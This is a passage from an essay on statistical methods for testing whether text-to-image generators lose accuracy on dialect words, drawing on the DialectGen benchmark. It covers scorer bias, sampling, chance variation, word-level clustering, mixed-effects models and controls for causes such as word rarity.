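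Separate corrections for the two sides also give the relative drop, which is 0.27/0.82 = 33% here, compared with 30% from the automatic scores.

Having people rate the standard pictures of some pairs and the dialect pictures of others would remove the bias, but it would lose the precision gained from pairing. Gao and colleagues found that rating two translation systems on different inputs, instead of the same ones, increased the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the data set. If the same person rates both pictures of a pair, any tendency to rate every picture generously also cancels out.

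The rated pairs should also be drawn at random so that they represent the unrated ones, because the method assumes that the scorer's average error is the same in both. If people rate only the most striking failures, or the pairs with the largest drop in automatic score, the scorer's errors on those pairs could be quite different from its usual ones.

Researchers can sample some pairs more heavily than others if they know each pair's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 pairs use Indian English, with an average gap of 0.11 between human and automatic differences, and that the other 1,600 have an average gap of 0.01. The average gap over all the pairs is 0.03. If people rate 50 pairs from each group, the unweighted average gap is 0.06, and the estimate is 0.30 instead of 0.27. Each rated Indian English pair represents 8 pairs in the benchmark,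 and each of the others represents 32. Weighting the gaps by those numbers gives the correct average, (8 × 0.11 + 32 × 0.01)/40 = 0.03. Weighting cannot correct the estimate if some pairs had no chance of selection.

Unequal draws can be more efficient than equal ones. Mozer recommends collecting more ratings where the scorer's errors vary most, a rule survey statisticians have used since 1934. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) found that the gains from sampling within groups add to the gains from control variates. For a benchmark like DialectGen, the natural groups are the dialects and the two prompt lengths. Each model also needs its own rated sample. VQAScore understated the drop for VideoCrafter-2 on detailed prompts and overstated it for DALL-E 3 with rewriting, so applying one model's correction to the other would increase the error.

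Researchers should fix the sampling plan before the ratings come in. If they use early ratings to choose which pairs people rate next, the chances of selection depend on the results, and the formulas above no longer hold. Most existing methods assume a fixed plan, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, although newer ones can handle changes to the plan as ratings come in. The scorer must stay fixed too, because companies sometimes update their models without notice, and a correction measured on one version may be wrong for the next version's scores.

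## Telling a difference from chance

Even fair, unbiased scores can differ by luck. The fifth premise therefore requires the difference to be larger than chance would produce.

The results of a paired-prompt test vary by chance for four reasons. The generator starts each picture from a random seed. The researchers try each word in only a few of the possible sentences. The words are a sample of the dialect's vocabulary. A different set of raters would have given somewhat different ratings. A study can reduce the noise from each source only by adding more of that source, whether seeds, sentences, words or raters. Fifty pictures of "a man selling brinjal" measure the response to that prompt precisely, but they give no information about another dialect word, such as "dicky".

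### The same prompt twice

The simplest way to measure the noise from seeds is a same-prompt control, in which the researcher runs the reference prompt twice with fresh seeds and scores the gap between the two sets of pictures. Only the seeds have changed, so any gap is due to chance, and a word effect has to exceed it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used the same idea to detect changes in a model's behavior after retraining. Two samples from an unchanged model should show no difference, so any difference between them is noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, two tests of the same language model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

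How to use the control depends on the measure. When the measure is an average difference in scores, chance differences can be positive or negative, so the control's average should be close to zero. The useful figure is its typical distance from zero.

The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so chance flips don't cancel out. Suppose every standard prompt produces a correct picture 85% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of cases. If a quarter of the pairs flipped when "brinjal" replaced "eggplant", that rate alone would not be evidence that the word mattered. More flips from right to wrong than from wrong to right would be evidence that the new word lowered accuracy.

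Each model needs its own control because some models vary more than others when given the same prompt repeatedly. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models 100 medical cases and drew ten answers for each prompt. Swapping the patient's gender changed both models' answers on whether the patient could manage at home by about the same amount. The larger model's answers varied less from run to run, so the change exceeded random variation for that model but not for the smaller one.

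Across all edits, questions and models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise from repeated sampling. Only two of the 14 could also be distinguished from the effect of a harmless rewording, though that comparison used a different, stricter test. A same-prompt control can therefore rule out random seeds as the cause of a gap, but not a general sensitivity to wording.

Testing a single pair requires several outputs per prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, recommend a permutation test. The test pools the outputs from both prompts and shuffles them into two new groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the groups differ at least as much as the real ones. It estimates the probability of a gap at least this large if changing the prompt made no difference. They compare the meanings of text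 outputs, but the same method works with picture scores.

With one picture per prompt, there are only two ways to assign the pictures to the prompts, so the p-value for a drop can't be lower than 0.5. Three pictures per prompt allow 20 arrangements, which lowers the minimum to 0.05, and five allow 252, which lowers it to 0.004. Supporting a claim that a generator fails on one prompt therefore takes about five pictures for each prompt in the pair.

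Zhou and colleagues don't report how many pictures they generated per prompt. If there were at least two, they could run the control without generating more, by splitting each standard prompt's pictures into two halves. For the video models they would need new videos, because they generated only about one per prompt (4,110 videos for 4,200 prompts). They scored several frames from every video, but frames from the same video share a seed, so if the video shows the wrong object, most of its frames will too.

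### What pairing removes

Pairing removes some of this noise by subtracting the covariance between the two scores. To see what noise remains, we can split each score into the prompt's long-run average and the random variation in a single picture. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* splits scores this way for questions that a language model answers repeatedly.

Let V be the variance of the long-run averages between prompts, r the correlation of those averages within pairs, and E the variance between pictures from the same prompt. With n pairs and k pictures per prompt,

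variance of the average difference without pairing = (2V + 2E/k) / n

variance of the average difference with pairing = (2V(1 − r) + 2E/k) / n.

Pairing shrinks only the first term, because the seeds on the two sides are unrelated. Suppose that V and E are both 300 on a scale from 0 to 100, r is 0.8, and there are 100 pairs. These are the standard errors:

| Pictures per prompt | Without pairing | With pairing |
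|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Pairing reduces the standard error by less than a quarter with one picture per prompt and by nearly half with ten. Pairing helps little if r is close to zero, for instance when some words ruin every scene and others ruin none.

Extra pictures per prompt help little once 2E/k is small compared with 2V(1 − r). In the example, 100 pairs with ten pictures per prompt give a standard error of 1.3. For the same computing time, 1,000 pairs with one picture per prompt give 0.85, but people have to validate the extra 900 pairs.

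*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against eliminating the second term by setting a text model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. At zero, a question that the model would otherwise get right 51% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and one at 49% becomes one that it always gets wrong. In the paper's example, the variance between questions triples, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

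### Counting words instead of prompts

The formulas above treat the pairs as independent, but several pairs usually share a word. A generator that doesn't produce a car for "a parked whip" will probably also fail on "a second-hand whip", so the second failure adds little information.

Suppose that a benchmark has 2,100 pairs from 525 words, four per word. The differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.5 within a word. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.3/√2100 = 0.0065. With m pairs per word and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

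1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The standard error is therefore 0.0065 × √2.5 = 0.0104. The 2,100 pairs are worth only 840 independent ones.

The number of words matters more than the number of pairs, as the table shows for the same standard deviation and correlation.

| 2,100 pairs made from | Standard error | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 words, one pair each | 0.0065 | 2,100 |
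| 525 words, four pairs each | 0.0104 | 840 |
| 175 words, twelve pairs each | 0.0167 | 323 |

*DialectGen* also has several pairs per word, because it includes sets of concise and detailed prompts for each. Its 2,100 pairs therefore provide less evidence than 2,100 independent pairs would.

Real benchmarks show the same effect. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that the standard error of one model's DROP score was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages.

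One way to allow for shared words is to use a bootstrap that resamples whole words. The researcher draws 525 words at random from the original 525, putting each one back after it is drawn, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher keeps both sides of every pair belonging to each drawn word, then recalculates the drop for the whole sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the range of uncertainty. The bootstrap suits a relative drop because a relative drop is a ratio and has no simple formula for its standard error. Kaplan resampled whole questions in the same way for a test with six paraphrases of each question.

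### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Many of their experiments measured how people responded to lists of words. The analyses treated the participants as a sample of people in general, but treated the words as the only ones of interest. A significant result showed that new participants would probably respond to those words in the same way, but not that other words would produce the same effect. Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the usual tests could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

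Seeds in a paired-prompt test correspond to participants in an experiment. With enough pictures, a gap on 20 Indian English words will become statistically significant even if only three of the words cause it and another 20 words would show no gap.

Whether treating the words as fixed is a mistake depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in their accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider set. Someone who only wants to know how well a generator draws 20 particular words can treat those words as fixed, but anyone making a claim about Indian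 English has to treat them as a sample.

The words in *DialectGen* aren't a random sample. A margin of error can cover other words the same procedure might have selected, but not words the procedure excludes, such as those with no Standard American English equivalent.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can handle the words and the contexts (the sentences around them) in one calculation. For the differences between paired scores, it could be

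difference = average drop + word effect + context effect + remaining noise.

The average drop is a fixed effect, the one number the study is designed to estimate. The word and context effects are random effects. The model treats them as draws from a larger population and estimates how much they vary.

Researchers can estimate the context effect only if several words share a sentence frame, such as "a ___ on a table". *DialectGen* uses sentences written separately for each word, so the context effect would be hard to separate from the remaining noise.

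In the 525-word example, the total variance is 0.09, and a correlation of 0.5 means that the words account for half of it. The squared standard error is

0.045/525 + 0.045/2100,

which again gives a standard error of 0.0104. Only the second term shrinks when researchers add sentences for the same words. With 100 sentences per word, or 52,500 pairs, the standard error would still be 0.0093.

A mixed effects model can also use the raw scores. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes a model of reaction times with an intercept and a slope for every participant and every item. In a dialect test, a word's intercept would represent how hard its object is to draw under any name, and its slope how much the dialect name lowers the score. Pairing the prompts cancels the intercepts. If the slopes are left out, the model assumes that the dialect name lowers the score equally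 for every word, and its standard error will be too small.

Choosing the wrong random effects can also make the standard error too large. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a random effect for subjects only, which treats the language models as if they had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap between two of them was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for questions lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from simple paired differences. This statistical model has no random slopes for subjects, so it would not show whether one language model's lead was concentrated in a few subjects. A dialect study needs the corresponding slopes for words.

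If the outcome is right or wrong, researchers can use a generalized linear mixed model, which predicts the probability of success. Keller and colleagues applied such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. These mixed models can separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question, and they often give narrower ranges of uncertainty, but they rely on more assumptions. In simulations with right-or-wrong scores, Mandujano Reyes found that the fitting software could wrongly estimate the variation between groups as zero. Resampling whole words is a useful check on the results.

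### Right-or-wrong tasks

McNemar's test is a simpler choice for tasks with right and wrong answers, and Kostić and colleagues applied it to each model in their synonym study. It uses only the flips. If b items turn from right to wrong and c turn from wrong to right,

chi-squared = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two wordings, and between the first wording and the second, 60 answers go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right. The net loss is 20 correct answers, or 2 percentage points, but 10% of the answers flipped. Chi-squared is (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4.0, and the p-value is about 0.046.

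The logic resembles tossing a coin. If the wording made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would be unusual in 100 tosses. The 900 items that didn't flip don't help to decide the direction. The same net loss can therefore be strong or weak evidence:

| Turned wrong | Turned right | Net loss | Chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
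| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 20.0 | below 0.0001 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| 210 | 190 | 2 points | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The middle result is borderline. An exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.057 instead of 0.046, putting it just above the usual 0.05 threshold. It would be unwise to base a conclusion on that difference.

McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. If the 60 losses came from five words with twelve questions each, they would be closer to five independent observations than to 60. Researchers can resample whole words here too.

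### Which DialectGen results are large enough

Zhou and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor significance tests. Their averages don't show how much the scores vary between pairs, so outsiders can only estimate the margins of error roughly. One such estimate assumes that the 1,050 or so concise pairs cover 200 words, 40 for each dialect, and that the score differences have a standard deviation of 30 points out of 100 and a correlation of 0.5 within a word. Under these assumptions, the 95% margin of error for a model's average loss is about 3 points overall and 7 points for one dialect.

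The main result is far too large to be due to chance. Every model's average score dropped on both concise and detailed prompts, and the smallest drop was 9.5 points (DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting, on detailed prompts). The contrast between British and Indian English is also unlikely to be due to chance for most models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, lost 7 points on concise British prompts and 34 on Indian ones.

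The individual British losses are less certain. They range from 3 to 9 points for the image models, which is close to the margin. If the differences vary less for British words, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin falls to about 5 points. DALL-E 3's loss of 3.2 points would still be inconclusive, since the true figure could be zero or 8. All 13 image models lost something, but their results aren't independent, because they all received the same words and an unlucky sample would have affected every model.

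Many of the gaps between models are also too small to interpret. Two models tested on the same words share some of the noise. If their losses on individual pairs have a correlation of 0.6, the margin for the gap between them is about 3.5 percentage points of relative drop. These results for concise prompts are closer than that:

- DALL-E 2 (32.79%) and FLUX.1 (32.26%), the two image models with the largest drops.
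- DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting (18.25%) and gpt-image-1 (19.18%), the two with the smallest.
- Stable Diffusion 1.5 (27.06%) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (29.43%). The newer model may not be any less robust than the older one.

The gap of more than 13 points between the first two models and the next two is safe.

Anyone who searches the results for the largest gaps needs a wider margin, because 18 results allow 153 comparisons between models. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six comparisons was falsely significant, although each test had a false-positive rate of 5%. In the real comparison of six models, five of the 15 gaps were significant, but only three were still significant after correcting for the number of tests.

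The strictest common correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With 153 comparisons, the margin of error on the difference between two models grows from about 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points. FLUX.1's drop was 5.2 points larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5's. That difference would be convincing if the researchers had planned the comparison in advance, but not if they picked it from the table afterwards.

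The video models are harder to judge because the group generated only about one video per prompt. Wan 2.1 (47.33%) clearly did worse than Cosmos-1 (20.49%), but its gap with CogVideoX (42.55%) could easily be due to chance. The 0.7-point gain from prompt rewriting with Stable Diffusion 1.5 could also be due to chance, since the group tested it on only about 210 held-out pairs.

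## Which property of the word causes the difference

If a prompt pair is sound, the scoring is fair, and the drop is too large to be due to chance, then changing the word lowered the score. The sixth premise also requires the study to name the right property of the word as the cause. "Brinjal" belongs to Indian English, but it is also rarer than "eggplant", is spelled differently, and may split into a different number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It may also make the model more likely to set the scene in India. "Whip" also differs from "car" in having a common second meaning. A study that calls the drop a dialect effect attributes it to one of these differences.

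### The word, the dialect and ignorance

The easiest claim to support is that the word caused the drop. It means the generator would have scored higher if the prompt had contained "eggplant", which is what a paired test measures.

The claim that the dialect caused the drop is less clear, because nobody can make "brinjal" stop being Indian English while keeping everything else about it the same. The claim could mean that the model responds to the word as a sign of Indian English, for example by drawing a poorer scene. It could also mean that the dialect lowers the score indirectly, by making the word rare in the training data. In that case, dialect and rarity aren't competing explanations.

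Another claim is that the drop occurs because the model never learned what the word refers to. This is plausible for "brinjal", but less so for "whip", since a model might have learned both senses and still draw the leather whip by default. A model may also fail for this reason on words that don't belong to a dialect, such as "valise", an old-fashioned standard word for a small suitcase.

Someone in Chennai who wants a picture of a brinjal is equally badly served whatever the cause. The cause matters more to whoever has to fix the generator. Training it on more words would solve the problem if it hasn't learned the word, but might do nothing if it draws a poorer scene in response to the dialect.

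### How rare the dialect words are

Zhou and colleagues counted how often the *DialectGen* words appear in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures, and in mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. They used these as stand-ins for the training data of the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which isn't public.

They needed two measures, because a word like "whip" can be common without its dialect sense being common. For dialect words with no standard sense, they calculated

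dialect share = uses of the dialect word / (uses of the dialect word + uses of the SAE word).

For words that also have a standard sense, people read passages containing the word and labeled the sense in each:

dialect sense rate = uses in the dialect sense / all labeled uses.

Both measures would be 0.5 if the dialect and standard versions were equally common. The table shows the averages for LAION-2B beside the average drop in VQAScore on concise prompts across the 13 results from image models.

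| Dialect | Dialect share | Dialect sense rate | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 0.37 | 0.26 | 8.1% |
| African American | 0.09 | 0.03 | 26.3% |
| Singaporean | 0.07 | 0.00 | 24.2% |
| Indian | 0.03 | 0.00 | 38.7% |
| Chicano | 0.01 | 0.00 | 40.1% |

The dialects with the rarest words have the largest drops, and only the African American and Singaporean results are out of order. The shares are lower in mC4 (0.29 for British English), which Wan 2.1's encoder was trained on, and the group uses this to explain that model's poor results.

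This is decent evidence that rarity causes the difference, but there are only five data points, and the dialects differ in other ways too. For example, African American English has many words with a second sense, and the share of faulty pairs may vary between dialects.

The dialect share also measures how common the dialect word is relative to the SAE word, not how often the model encountered it. If an SAE word appears 10 million times, a dialect word with a share of 0.03 appears about 309,000 times, which is probably plenty to learn from. If the SAE word appears only 1,000 times, a dialect word with a share of 0.37 appears 587 times. A sense rate of 0.00 doesn't prove that the dialect sense is absent, either. If people labeled 20 passages for a word, there would be an 82% chance that none of them contained a sense that makes up one use in a hundred. The group doesn't report how many passages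 people labeled.

A comparison word by word would be more convincing than one between dialects, and the group already has the counts and the scores. It could fit the model

drop for a word = a + b × log(number of uses) + a separate amount for each dialect.

If rarity explains the differences between dialects, the separate amounts should be close to zero, and British words as rare as "brinjal" should lose about as much as "brinjal" does.

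### How surprising the wording is

Another way to measure unfamiliarity is to give the text to a language model and calculate its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A higher perplexity means the text was less predictable to the model. Perplexity reflects unusual spelling and word order as well as rare words.

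Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* on 400 test items that people had rewritten from standard Vietnamese into six regional varieties. The ratio in the table is the perplexity of the rewritten text divided by that of the standard text, both measured with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The loss is the average over ten language models and four tasks.

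| Region | Perplexity ratio | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | −0.42 (a gain) |
| South | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.23 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | 6.17 |

The regions are in the same order in both columns, except for two with almost equal ratios. The match is much worse when the same results are grouped by task. Multiple-choice questions had the lowest ratio (1.44) but lost 2.55 points, while deciding whether one sentence follows from another had a ratio of 2.24 and lost only 1.45 points. Tasks are harder to compare than regions, because some are scored differently and some have more room to fall, but Tran and colleagues rightly warn that a larger shift in perplexity need not cause a larger loss.

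The pattern across regions might also come from how heavily people rewrote the text. A sentence with four changed words is more surprising than one with a single change, and more likely to have lost some of its meaning. Reviewers found that 6.5% of the rewrites failed to preserve the meaning and another 21.4% preserved it only partly. Tran and colleagues don't report these figures by region. If the rewrites from Quang Binh to Hue changed the meaning most, that could explain part of their 6.17-point loss.

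### When more data is not enough

The simplest explanation for this is that models do badly on a variety when they were trained on little text from the places where people speak it. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, found results that don't fit this explanation. Everyday Spanish words vary by country. For example, a car is "coche" in Spain and "carro" in much of Latin America. Kawasaki told ten language models that they came from a particular country and asked which words they would usually use for a given thing. Local linguists had already recorded the right answers for 934 items.

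When the models chose from a list of words, all ten did worst on Chile, scoring between 0.125 and 0.152 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Yet Chile has the fourth most text of the 21 countries in the web collection that Kawasaki used as a guide to training data. Equatorial Guinea has the least, but its average score was the third highest, at 0.295, behind Spain (0.380) and Argentina.

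The difference may come from vocabulary. Equatorial Guinea's vocabulary is the third closest to Spain's, and Chile's is among the most distant. Across the countries, scores were more strongly related to this distance than to the amount of text. When the models had to answer "yes" or "no" about one word at a time, scores were more strongly related to the amount of text, and Equatorial Guinea came last on average.

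Kawasaki warns against a causal interpretation because the study covers only 21 countries and nobody outside the companies has seen the real training data. Chile's low scores may partly reflect how its linguists labeled the words. The test also covers only who uses a word, not what it means.

Even so, the result is a warning against measuring exposure by country, because the amount of text from a country can be a poor guide to how rare its distinctive words are. Chileans may write a great deal online while mostly using words that all Spanish speakers share, and India produces an enormous amount of English text, very little of which mentions a "dai". Kawasaki's findings therefore don't count against an explanation based on the rarity of individual words.

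Even the count for an individual word can mislead if the word often appears with other meanings. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) tested whether image generators given the titles of 767 famous artworks, albums, films and series produced pictures resembling the originals. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it compared the results with an open collection similar to the model's training data. Recognition was only modestly related to the number of training pictures connected with the title, and more strongly related to how distinctive the title was among the captions (rank correlation 0.50 for still images).

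"The Kiss" and "Wish You Were Here" are frequent in the captions, yet the generator almost never produced the painting or the album cover. People presumably also use these ordinary phrases to caption many other pictures. Similarly, most captions containing "crib" probably describe a baby's bed, and more of them don't help a generator learn the sense "house".

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also replaced one word of each title with a close synonym, turning "The Scream" into "The Shriek". All five generators recognized fewer of the works. This shows how much can depend on an exact word when the model has learned it as a label for a particular picture. It isn't a failure to understand the synonym, since "The Shriek" isn't the name of Munch's painting.

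### Teaching the encoder the words

Correlations can't show whether ignorance caused the drop, because rare words differ from common ones in so many ways. An experiment can do better by teaching a model the words and testing it again, as Zhou and colleagues did when they retrained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the final version of their method, the average dialect score rose from 57.8 to 77.7, almost the 77.9 that the original model scored on standard prompts. The gap between standard and dialect prompts nearly vanished in every dialect:

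| Dialect | Gap before retraining (points) | Gap after retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| British | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Chicano | 26.0 | 1.3 |
| Indian | 31.1 | 0.4 |
| Singaporean | 23.6 | −3.0 |

Similar retraining raised the dialect score of Stable Diffusion XL from 62.5 to 86.0 and that of Wan 2.1 from 51.6 to 75.0. Retraining the part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that draws the picture, without changing the encoder, was much less effective. The two methods tested reached dialect scores of 60.9 and 63.5, and both greatly lowered the scores on ordinary captions.

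The retrained encoder works with the original drawing component, so that component could already draw a squid. The original encoder did not turn "sotong" into the right instructions. The retrained model still splits "sotong" into the same tokens, yet the drop is gone, so spelling and token count are less likely to be causes in themselves.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the encoder failing to recognize the word, because the retraining removes several differences at once. Pushing the output for "a man selling brinjal" toward the output for "a man selling eggplant" trains the encoder to map "brinjal" to the right vegetable, but it probably also weakens any association between the word and India. If that association contributed to the drop, the retraining would have removed its contribution too.

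Training the encoder on the benchmark's pairs also teaches it the benchmark's mistakes. After training on "broken glass" and "broken mirror", the encoder should treat the first as a request for the second. After training on "an old crib" and the house it is meant to describe, the model should stop producing baby beds. Scores on these pairs rise even if the original pictures were reasonable, so a nearly complete recovery can't show that the whole 20-point gap came from words the encoder hadn't learned.

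The result also depends on whether the test words appeared in the training set, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. If they put a random 80% of the pairs in the training set, almost every test word also appeared there. A typical word has around eight pairs, since there are about 273 words and 2,100 pairs. If one of those eight is in the test set, the chance that none of the other seven is in the training set is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

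Even with an overlap, the experiment would show that the encoder can learn "brinjal" from a few sentences and use it in a new one. That would support the claim that much of the drop occurred because the encoder had not learned the word. But it would not show that the model had improved on Indian English in general, because it might still fail on every Indian English word outside the training set.

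Teaching an encoder that a sotong is a squid gives it no information about what a dai is. Without overlap, untaught words could recover completely only if the encoder already represented their meanings and something more general kept it from using them. That seems unlikely, so the size of the gain suggests that the words did overlap.

A cleaner experiment would teach the encoder half of the words and test it on all of them. If results improved only for the taught words, the best explanation would be that the encoder had not previously learned those words. If results improved for the untaught words too, the retraining must have changed something broader, such as how the encoder handles unfamiliar words.

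### Control prompts for each property

Researchers who can't retrain a model can still separate some of the explanations by adding control prompts that each share some properties with the dialect word and lack others.

Using a rare SAE synonym, such as "valise" for "suitcase" or "horologe" for "clock", tests whether rarity can cause the difference by itself. The rare words should be about as common in picture captions as the dialect words, since a word familiar from novels can still be very rare in captions.

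A misspelling, such as "a man selling eggplnat", tests whether an unfamiliar string of letters is enough to cause the difference. An invented word, such as "a man selling florp", shows how the generator scores when it can use only the rest of the prompt. All the pictures still have to be scored against the standard prompt, here "a man selling eggplant".

Suppose that a study tested a hundred words of each kind and found these average losses:

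| Change to the prompt | Loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Misspelled SAE word | 5 |
| Equally rare SAE synonym | 22 |
| Dialect word | 30 |
| Invented word | 34 |

Odd spelling would then explain little of the difference. Rarity would account for about 22 of the 30 points lost on dialect words, and something else about the words would account for the other 8. The generator would get almost no useful information from the dialect words, since they would score only 4 points better than nonsense words.

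The invented word is especially helpful for words with a second sense. Given "a man driving his florp", a generator will probably draw some sort of vehicle, because that is what people drive. If "a man driving his whip" scores lower, the model's lack of a learned slang sense can't explain the difference, because it has no learned sense of "florp" either. The familiar sense of "whip" must be lowering the score.

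None of these controls is perfect. "Valise" may lead a generator to draw a man in old-fashioned clothes, and an invented word may resemble a real one or make the generator print "FLORP" on a shop sign. Using many words of each kind helps limit the effect of such accidents. The rare synonyms also need the same validation as the dialect pairs, since a bad synonym lowers the score because its meaning differs rather than because it is rare.

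The choice of control can change the conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' tests of email assistants, most of the dialects appear harmful compared with a plain rewording, but no worse than grammatical errors that belong to no dialect.

### Comparison with a real change of meaning

A control prompt can also be written to change the meaning. A good generator's picture should change a lot when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a measure called SemVarEffect.

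Each test item has three sentences. The original might be "a cat chasing a mouse". One rearrangement changes the meaning ("a mouse chasing a cat"), and the other keeps it ("a mouse being chased by a cat"). The generator draws one picture for each sentence, and a language model scores how well a picture fits a sentence on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the score is for the right objects and half for the right relation between them. Writing S(sentence, picture) for that score, the change between the original sentence A and a rearranged sentence B is

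change = |S(A, picture of B) − S(A, picture of A)| + |S(B, picture of B) − S(B, picture of A)|.

The first part measures how much worse or better sentence A fits the new picture than its own. The second does the same for sentence B. If the generator draws a cat chasing a mouse both times, both parts are close to zero. The final measure is

SemVarEffect = change when B has a different meaning − change when B has the same meaning.

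Ideally the first change is close to 1 and the second is 0. Zhu and colleagues treat a result below 0.5 as a sign that the generator isn't responding to meaning.

They tested 13 generators, and the best two, CogView-3-Plus and Ideogram 2, scored only 0.20 with GPT-4o as the scorer. These are three of the results:

| Generator | Average fit to the prompt | Change, different meaning | Change, same meaning | SemVarEffect |
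|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The published changes are rounded, so the subtraction is off by 0.01 in the first two rows. Three other language models, used as scorers, gave the best two generators values between 0.09 and 0.18. All of these generators date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

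Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures changed by 0.34 when the meaning changed and by 0.33 when it stayed the same, so the first figure alone does not show a response to meaning. Much of both figures could be the effect of a new random seed, since the measure uses absolute values and chance differences can't cancel out. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes most of this noise, as well as any general sensitivity to wording.

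A dialect study could borrow the idea by adding the prompt "a man selling cucumber" to the eggplant and brinjal prompts. If the pictures for "brinjal" fit "a man selling eggplant" as badly as the cucumber pictures do, using "brinjal" has had the same effect as asking for a different vegetable. It would be better to leave out the second part of the formula, which requires the scorer to understand "brinjal".

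SemVarEffect also can't replace an ordinary score because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a generator could score well on it while consistently drawing blue oranges and green bananas.

The same study tested whether unbalanced training data explains these failures. Zhu and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion XL on 80 pictures of cats chasing dogs and 80 of dogs chasing cats, then asked for other animals and people chasing each other. Only 3 of 30 pictures were right in either direction for a mouse and a cat, and 4 or 5 of 30 for a bull and a man. They conclude that the main problem is understanding relationships, not unbalanced data. They may be right, but 160 pictures can hardly balance the huge collection that the model had already learned from. In *DialectGen*, by contrast, a short retraining almost closed the gap, perhaps because linking a new word to something a generator can already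 draw is much easier than teaching it who is chasing whom.

### Why one pair can point the wrong way

Studies of stereotypes in language models often compare a single pair of sentences, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". If the model gives the first a higher probability, the researchers conclude that it associates boys with mathematical ability. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this inference can lead to contradictions and proposes adding a second pair with the opposite attribute.

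The worked example uses Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Each figure is the average log probability per token of an ending, given the beginning "Boys" or "Girls". Figures closer to zero mean a higher probability.

| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The negative difference in the first row suggests that the model associates girls with being good at math. But the second row suggests, even more strongly, that it associates them with being bad at math. Perhaps the model simply finds any statement about math more likely after "Girls". Whatever the reason, this general preference affects both rows, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

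−0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15.

The positive result means the model links being good at math slightly more with boys than with girls, which is the opposite of what the first pair alone suggested.

The effect is small. Based on these figures, if the model were limited to the two endings, it would choose "good" about 53% of the time for boys and 49% for girls. Stepanova and colleagues found that single pairs produced contradictory results like these for 17% to 30% of the stereotypes they tested, across nine models and four languages.

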